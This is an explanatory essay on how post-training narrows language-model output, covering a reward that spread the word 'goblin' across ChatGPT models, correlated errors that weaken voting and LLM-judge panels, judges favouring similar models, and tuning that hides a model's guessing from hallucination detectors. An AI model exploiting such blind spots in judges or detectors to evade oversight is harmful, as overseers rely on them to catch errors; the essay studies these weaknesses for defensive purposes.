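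### Goblins: how a reward gets into the next model's data

A loss of diversity measured at one training stage may have originated in the training of a teacher model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers for the Think models, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed its answers, the Think models would learn the narrower range during SFT, and a stage-by-stage measurement would attribute the loss to SFT.

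OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related chain of events in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the share of responses that mentioned goblins rose by 175%, and mentions of gremlins rose by 52%. OpenAI traced the creatures, which usually appeared in metaphors, to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

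The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same training tasks without those words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, goblin mentions rose by almost the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also found many answers that mentioned the creatures in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which the reward makes the word more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become SFT examples, and training on them makes the word more common still. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

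OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. The account doesn't separate how much of the spread came from reusing answers and how much directly from RL, and it measures the frequency of particular words, not overall diversity. Goblins only make the output tiresome, but a reward that mistakenly encouraged something harmful could spread it in the same way.

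### Fewer errors, or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes, which nobody would want back. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 40% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer the remaining 20%. If two answers count as 0 apart when they are of the same kind and 1 apart otherwise, the average distance is

$$1-(0.4^2+0.4^2+0.2^2)=0.64.$$

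Before tuning, the average distance between answers is 0.64 overall and 0.5 among correct answers. A tuned model that uses each method half the time scores 0.5 on both measures, so it has lost diversity only by eliminating errors. Another tuned model that always uses method A scores 0 on both. Its drop is 0.64 overall and 0.5 among correct answers, so 78% of its lost diversity is a narrowing of the correct answers it gives.

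Karouzos and colleagues made this split on six tasks where a program can check the answers. With $D_a$ for the diversity of all answers and $D_c$ for the diversity of correct ones, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c(\text{base})-D_c(\text{tuned})}{D_a(\text{base})-D_a(\text{tuned})}.$$

Some of the shares they state do not match the diversity scores in their own table. The last column below gives the shares calculated from those scores with the formula. Most are for the finished Think and Instruct models, but the HumanEval figure is for Instruct only.

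| Task | Share stated | Share calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% |

The 38% for MBPP may be the share of the loss that comes from removing errors, not the share from narrowing among correct answers. If the calculated shares are right, narrowing among correct answers accounts for most of the loss on every task except HumanEval. The base model got almost nothing right on HumanEval at the first attempt, so most of its diversity was among wrong answers.

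Even the corrected shares are approximate. Measuring the distance between correct answers to a problem requires at least two of them, so the base model's score leaves out many problems that the tuned models solved. The base model's correct answers probably come from easier problems, which may have fewer or more possible solutions than the rest.

Less diversity among correct answers does no harm when one right answer is enough. It matters more when a user samples several answers and takes the most common one, because repeated samples help only if they differ. On one set of algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with the Think model, whose reasoning was switched off. Each was right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the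 Think model's by 7.

A program can't check whether a story is correct, so another language model judged which stories were better. It preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, even though both finished models had lost 63% of their diversity. Each reader gets a better story, but it is more like the stories other readers get.

Switching off the written reasoning shows why it helps to look at quality and diversity together. Karouzos and colleagues write that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the habit of reasoning first. That holds for maths and contested topics. But their scores for summaries rose considerably:

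| Summaries of | Diversity with reasoning | Without | Preferred to a reference summary, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Quality fell as diversity rose, so some of the recovered diversity may have come from bad summaries. The researchers had no way to mark summaries as correct, so they could not make the same split as for maths.

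### A narrow default or a lost ability?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish default collapse, where a model's ordinary answers to contested questions concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, where the model can no longer take another perspective on request. A model with default collapse may still be steerable, and they tested whether training on one view damages steerability.

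The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. The questions cover six such oppositions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each side of each opposition, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model to favour that side and tested it on unseen questions. They did this with SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on another.

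All three methods produced both effects. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Likelihood training should have this effect here, because every training example took the same side. The default also carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and to answers in the models' own words.

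As training continued, the models became worse at taking the other side, even when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. When writing freely, they could sometimes still argue for a side they no longer chose in the multiple-choice test, but this ability later declined too. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model led to a greater decline.

The researchers then tested why the instructions had stopped working. A model might still be able to identify the answer that fits the requested view but not give it, or it might have lost the ability to identify it. They asked the models only to identify the answer that matched a described view. The models failed to do this on most of the questions where steering had failed, and their ability to identify the matching answer declined at a similar rate to their ability to follow the steering instructions.

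A short round of extra training on identification questions raised both abilities in Llama 3.1 from near zero to above 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the model still had the other perspective after the earlier training but could not easily use it. However, the identification questions and the steering instructions were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task.

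Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training data one-sided, and they do not present their models as typical of deployed ones, which are trained on many goals at once. Their experiment shows that testing only default answers can miss part of the damage. A company may want a cautious default for contested questions, but a model that can no longer recognise the other side cannot serve users who ask for that side.

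## When does sameness make a model's errors harder to catch?

Many safeguards catch mistakes by looking for disagreement. A doubtful user asks the question again, a company takes the most common of several answers, or a second model checks the first model's work. None of this helps if every answer contains the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models each check a program for security holes, each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

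$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5\,(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086.$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. If the five models are instead always wrong about the same programs, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid for four extra checks that catch no additional errors.

Real models fall between these extremes. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, describes the middle ground by letting some questions be harder than others for every model. Each question has its own chance of error, which follows a beta distribution, and a wider distribution means a higher correlation $\rho$ between two models' errors. The table applies this to five checkers with a 10% error rate. The second column is the effective number of votes,

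$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the $n$ correlated ones.

| Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.5 between errors removes more than 80% of the benefit of voting. It also makes a unanimous wrong verdict about 2,400 times as likely as it would be if errors were independent, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks.

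The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose the five models all give the same verdict on half the programs and err independently on the other half. Their errors again correlate at 0.5, but the majority is wrong only 5.4% of the time.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of requests. One has a 1% chance of failing each time it runs any prompt. The other always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A benchmark that runs each of 10,000 different prompts once would find about 100 failures in each system, but the two need different safeguards.

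| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a majority vote of three | 0.03% | 1% |
| Chance that a failed prompt fails again | 1% | 100% |
| Failures when a prompt that passed runs 1,000 more times | about 10 | 0 |
| Failures when 1,000 copies receive the same new prompt | about 10 | usually 0, but all 1,000 for 1% of prompts |

Retrying and voting help with the random system but not with the repeatable one, where testing works better. A tester who finds a bad prompt can run it again, look for the cause and confirm that a fix worked. In the random system, the tester would need about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, and a pass wouldn't guarantee that the next run would also pass. But testing protects users only from failures on the kinds of prompt that the testers tried. An attacker who finds a bad prompt for the repeatable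 system can also use it successfully every time and share it with others.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the random share of a fixed model's error its error-incoherence. Measured with squared error (the paper's main text uses KL divergence), this share is 99% for the random system and 0% for the repeatable one. A model can make fewer errors overall and still have a larger random share.

A model that loses output diversity repeats its errors more consistently. If it answered one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, sharpening its probabilities makes it almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. Asking the second question again would have exposed the error before sharpening, but seldom does afterwards.

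Existing models make both kinds of error. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning from one model and takes the most common final answer, has raised accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by up to 18 points, according to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026). Gains that large mean many of the errors were random. The results differ for factual questions. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) tested ways of polling models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the compute. The conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reports that the models often agreed because they made the same mistakes.

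### When does a different model help?

Replacing repeated samples with answers from different models can work very well. Ning Liu took 12 solutions to each problem from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right 11 times. When Qwen scored its own solutions and picked the best, it was right 9 times. A panel of four models from different companies, including Qwen, was right 17 times, picking the correct answer on every problem where Qwen's solutions included it. Different models kept their advantage in comparisons that matched them for accuracy, which suggests that the panel's gain didn't come only from its other members being better at mathematics.

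The panel works when models that are wrong give different answers. Answers to the competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that are wrong will rarely give the same one. All four panel members gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3% of a set of graduate science questions, and 14% of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. No voting rule can catch those errors, because all the votes are the same. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is safe, any two models that are wrong give the same answer.

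*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a majority vote also did slightly worse than the best single model. On questions that offered a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal answer, the vote chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time and the best model 33.7%.

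Developers also use language models as judges of other models' answers, often in panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

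With that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The panel's nine judges were all wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

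A third of these pairs came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Human annotators also shared some errors, but Kohli's effective number for them was higher, at 5.8.

### Do models from different companies share mistakes?

Answers to open-ended requests give weak evidence on this question. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. But Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical similarity of answers that express different ideas at 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range may reflect little more than a shared topic and format. Similar answers also need not be shared errors, since two models that both compare time to a river have not made a mistake.

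*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had developed them.

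Random picking is a weak baseline, because test writers include wrong options meant to tempt people. Two students with different teachers would also often choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues' figures therefore show that models' errors overlap, but not that they overlap more than people's do.

The overlap matters for a safeguard whatever its cause. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, sometimes by a lot when both came from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B.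 Yet Llama was right more often than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% compared with 41%.

Goel and colleagues adjusted for the agreement that two independent models would reach by chance, so that their measure would separate similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors are unrelated. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their score is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it by this measure, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

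They then compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report the same pattern in newer models, which had to decide which of two answers was better:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
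| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six large models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Judges from three different companies still made correlated errors, but they were useful as a panel. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the fewest effective votes and also the most accurate majority. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same panel's majority was right on 68% of pairs, below its members' average of 71%, though this may be partly because ties counted as wrong. The mixed panel did best on that dataset, at 71.3%.

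Some of the correlation between accurate judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the answer key. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs. Each judge then appears to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors correlate at 0.33, because all three are usually marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for their ten small-model judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few false ones had little effect. Label errors could also account for part of the trend that Kim and Goel found.

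*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest error correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecast's error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and every forecaster faces the same outcome. If three forecasters knew nothing about a series of coin tosses and each predicted 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at 0.86.

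Models can also disagree a great deal. In a study for a fact-checking company, Jordanova (2026) had five leading models rate 997 user-submitted claims on a five-level scale from true to false. The models did not reach consensus on 63% of the claims, but their most distant verdicts were two or more levels apart on only 23%.

### Shared data or shared tuning?

If models share errors because they learned from the same text, a company could look for a checker with different training data. If tuning pushes models towards the same errors, the company would need to change the tuning. Existing studies do not separate these causes well.

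Several results are consistent with shared training data causing models to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture, with other listed characteristics held constant. Models with the same architecture may also derive from the same pre-trained model. A misconception widespread on the internet would reach every company's model even without tuning.

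The evidence conflicts on whether tuning makes models' errors more similar. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge preferences, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included. The test would not reveal an effect that appears only with full-scale tuning.

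A better test would compare several companies' base models with their tuned versions on the same questions. Errors that the base models already share would point to pre-training data, and more shared errors after tuning would point to the later stages. The test would still not fully separate the two causes, because companies that fine-tune on answers from the same teacher model share both data and tuning.

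Judges might also agree for reasons unrelated to their training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that both were wrong in the same places. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the marking scheme as possible causes, but its data were not enough to distinguish between them.

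### When ten samples repeat one wrong answer

Some hallucination detectors work by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they disagree. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If ten answers split 5–3–2 among three birthplaces, the entropy is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten name the same town, the entropy is 0, whether or not the town is right.

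Preference tuning can hide that a model is guessing. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, ten samples will all agree only 0.6% of the time. If tuning at $\beta=0.1$ raises the first answer to 98%, as it would when 60% of raters prefer it, all ten samples will agree about 82% of the time, so a detector that looks for disagreement between samples will usually find none.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues, in their paper on character names, write that after alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all fall into a single cluster of meaning. The figure comes from Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax*, which collected ten answers to each of 790 questions. The two ends of the range come from two ways of grouping the answers to the same questions, not from differences between models.

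The 40% comes from a rule that groups answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so it measures wording more than meaning. The 79% comes from grouping answers whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. That rule may merge answers that differ in substance, since "born in Lyon" and "born in Lille" are nearly the same sentence. Liu also reports that, under the letter-pair rule, the share of single-cluster questions rose from 28% to 55% as the required overlap went from 0.3 to 0.5. This is puzzling because a stricter requirement should create more clusters and so lower the share.

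The rate also varies with the model and the length of the answer. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200, but in another test, on 200 questions, it was still 33.5% at the higher limit. With the letter-pair rule, the rate on those 200 questions was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, far below the rate for the tuned Qwen3-14B. So the cited range can't be assumed to hold for aligned models in general.

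Liu scored the detectors by how often they rate a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. On single-cluster questions, sampling-based detectors scored exactly 0.5 by definition, because every such question has an entropy of 0 and the detectors can't rank the answers. Uncertainty measured from the model's token probabilities scored 0.60 on these questions, because a model can be uncertain about individual words and still give the same answer each time.

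That signal is also weak, scoring between 0.52 and 0.60 across all the questions, depending on how Liu judged correctness. A model that has learned a popular misconception may be confident in it before any tuning, so TruthfulQA is a hard test for every measure of uncertainty. On school maths problems, where errors are more often slips, token probabilities scored 0.72. Answer length alone scored 0.85, since longer solutions were more often wrong.

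### Confidence after tuning

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Likelihood training rewards calibration, but preference tuning doesn't. In the example above, an answer that should have had a probability of 60% ends up with 98%. Slocum and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO tend to make models highly confident whether or not they are accurate.

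Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check creates the same pressure. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that gives the answers in those proportions is right $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time, while one that always gives A is right 60% of the time. Always giving A earns more reward and better serves a user who wants one answer, but the model's samples no longer show that A has a 40% chance of being wrong.

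For multiple-choice questions, Slocum and colleagues note that developers can largely correct the overconfidence by raising the temperature. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, a temperature of 10 would turn 98% back into about 60%. This works because the scores preserve the ranking and relative strength of the options, and only their scale is wrong. In longer texts, a high temperature soon produces nonsense, so this correction doesn't help detectors that sample whole answers. When Slocum and colleagues changed the tuning objective to reward variety separately, calibration on multiple-choice tests improved, which supports their view that the usual objective causes part of the problem.

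Overconfidence also appears in more recent measurements, though they do not show that tuning caused it. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, answers that the best single model rated 80% to 90% likely to be right were right about 65% of the time. In the same range, a system that learned to combine several models' answers was right 78% of the time. Mingyi Liu found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers less well in Qwen3-14B (0.49) than in Qwen3-4B (0.54) or a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (0.62), but three models are too few to show a trend with size.

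Besides sampling a model or reading its token probabilities, users can ask it to state its confidence in words. Liu points to research in which instruction tuning made these statements more accurate. This is plausible, given that GPT-4o could describe a distribution of answers much better than it could sample from one. Stated confidence still needs checking against known answers, because a model that has learned a misconception can report 95% confidence in it every time.

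## When does sameness narrow what people know, write and are taken to think?

If a chatbot leaves the same details out of every answer about the Berlin Wall, no single reader loses much, but thousands of readers all learn the same few facts. This collective loss is a safety problem if it makes serious harm possible or disables a safeguard, a fairness problem if it mainly affects particular groups, and a matter of taste otherwise.

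### What people learn from chatbots

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that imply each other. Each topic's score is the effective number of different claims, calculated with the Vendi score's formula, using each group's share of the claims in place of the eigenvalues. Grouping by implication separates contradictory claims that embeddings can rate as similar. For example, embeddings gave a similarity of 0.94 to the statements that Claude Shannon is and is not the father of information theory.

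The first 40 Google results for a topic contained 3,110 effective claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than the search results. The true gap is probably larger, because 40 pages sample the web less completely than 200 responses sample a model's output. The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which the University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), misreports as GPT-5 being at least 18.7% less varied.

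Newer models did better in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 made the largest gains. Giving models search results to read before they answered also raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600.

But the score counts distinct claims whether or not they are true. Suppose one model makes 100 true claims about a topic, each equally often, and another divides its output evenly among those claims and 100 false ones. The first scores 100 and the second 200. Surprisingly, the study found that small models produced more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, and the study did not check the claims for accuracy. Errors are less likely to explain why scores improved over time, since newer models generally make fewer of them.

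The comparison also covers what is available rather than what people read. Few people open 40 pages, and those who open only the top result all see the same page.

For eight countries, the researchers also compared the models' claims about local people and events with Wikipedia. In five, the claims reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true in none. Some of this is unsurprising, since the prompts were in English. It is still a fairness problem, because someone who asks in English about Brazilian history gets less of what Brazilians have written about it.

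Sameness is not yet a safety problem, because a reader who doubts a chatbot can still check other sources. If AI-written text came to dominate search results, readers would lose an independent way to notice mistakes that the models share. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting AI-written text in the collections that models search, because the gain from search may depend on people having written the sources.

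### Edited writing

Many people write a text themselves and have a model improve it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), using 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase the texts or correct the grammar, then scored how complex the writing was.

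They report that the variance of these scores fell by 21% to 50%, which corresponds to SD ratios of 0.89 to 0.71. This is a milder compression than most models show in simulated surveys. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the edits preserved meaning, because 87% of the edited texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This is weak evidence, since another embedding model scored two contradictory statements about Claude Shannon at 0.94. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. In a separate experiment with people, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

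Editing also made it harder to infer an author's traits from their writing. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied them to the edited versions. For political affiliation, the accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing scores 0.49. On the edited texts, the classifiers were also more likely to label an author as older, male or a Democrat. A classifier trained on edited texts might recover some of the lost accuracy.

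Whether this loss is bad depends on who is reading. It protects writers from employers or governments that want to profile them, but it could also hide signs of depression or suicidal thoughts from a service that screens for them, which would be a safety problem. Sourati and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, and they mostly measured changes in style.

Evidence from everyday writing is less certain. The researchers analysed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 research abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of writing complexity trended downwards in all three collections, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. The test for the stories could easily mislead, because it used the previous 20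 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

Models pose a more direct threat to peer review, a safeguard that is supposed to catch bad research. Jaques examined reviews at a large AI conference, where models had generated 21% of them. The generated reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance, and their scores were a point higher on average. But this is a shift in the average rather than a loss of variety, and it could let weak papers through even if lenient reviews varied as much as strict ones.

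### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

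| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty, compared with writing alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Increase in similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range without AI | 10.7% | 8.9% |

"Usefulness" here means roughly how publishable a story was. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored high gained little or nothing.

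The stories could seem more novel even as they became more alike because each rater read only six of them, so a twist that GPT-4 had suggested to many writers could still look original. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma in which each writer benefits from using the model, but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would be closer to its group than a randomly chosen unassisted piece about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was stronger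 when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip.

How much sameness matters in fiction depends on taste, and many readers might accept slightly more similar stories if each one is better. It could matter more when an organisation asks many people for ideas because it wants different ones. For example, a team looking for ways an attacker might break into a power station gains little from a tenth member who repeats the model's first suggestion.

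Users can also try to get more varied output. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers with access to five ideas produced better stories than writers with access to one, and their stories were no more alike. Rewording the prompt may not be enough, though. Wright and colleagues used 200 prompts per topic, and the models still produced fewer different claims than a web search.

### Do the effects last?

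The narrowing is easy to reverse if people return to their own ideas as soon as they close the chatbot. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that it continues into later tasks done without AI, but Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that this result rests on a small group of studies. Their evidence from outside the laboratory also rests on a small group of studies.

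The clearest lasting influence so far is on vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, those who talked briefly with a chatbot began using its words and continued to do so after an unrelated task.

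This shows that people pick up a model's habits, but not that their language is becoming less varied. Someone who starts to say "delve" and still says "explore" uses more words than before. Language would become less varied if millions of people replaced different words with the same one. Doing an unrelated task during an experiment also creates only a short delay, and none of these studies shows a lasting effect on what people believe or how well societies solve problems.

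### Simulated publics

Some companies now sell synthetic respondents that answer questions as if they were customers or voters. If their answers vary too little, the results leave out people with unusual needs.

Suppose that life satisfaction in a population of one million averages 7 out of 10 and follows a normal curve, and that a government wants to help everyone below 3.5. With the standard deviation that Powdthavee found among real people with similar incomes, about 53,000 people fall below 3.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna's standard deviation and the same average, about 25 do. A government that relied on the model would conclude that it hardly needed a programme. In Powdthavee's data, the models broadly identified the income groups where very low satisfaction was most concentrated, but they often misestimated how common it was. They could therefore help a government decide which income groups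 to focus on, but not how much to budget.

Accurate averages do not rule out this error. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups from the viewpoint of different imaginary people. Its average ratings were close to those in a large American survey. But a system that gave every imaginary person the survey's average rating for each group would match those averages perfectly.

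Results for subgroups are worse. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a comparison by G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer. Models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and party voting intention by 4 to 23 percentage points. Errors for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points, but reached 15 for Black respondents on one question and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Some of the largest errors may come from the human survey, because a sample with few Pacific Islanders gives an unreliable figure for them. Across 18 models, Shor, Kennedy and Austin still found weaknesses on subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording (*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, January 2026).

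Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked 3,200 people in the United States open-ended questions about topics such as immigration and what it is like to belong to their own group, then had four models answer as members of 16 groups. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three. Raising the temperature increased the variety a little, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense at 1.4, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. These were 2023 models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

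Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to cross-entropy because, they say, it rewards a model for producing likelier text. They do not test this explanation, and their argument has a gap, since cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the true proportions. Later narrowing, including preference tuning's tendency to amplify majorities, better explains the flattening in the GPT models.

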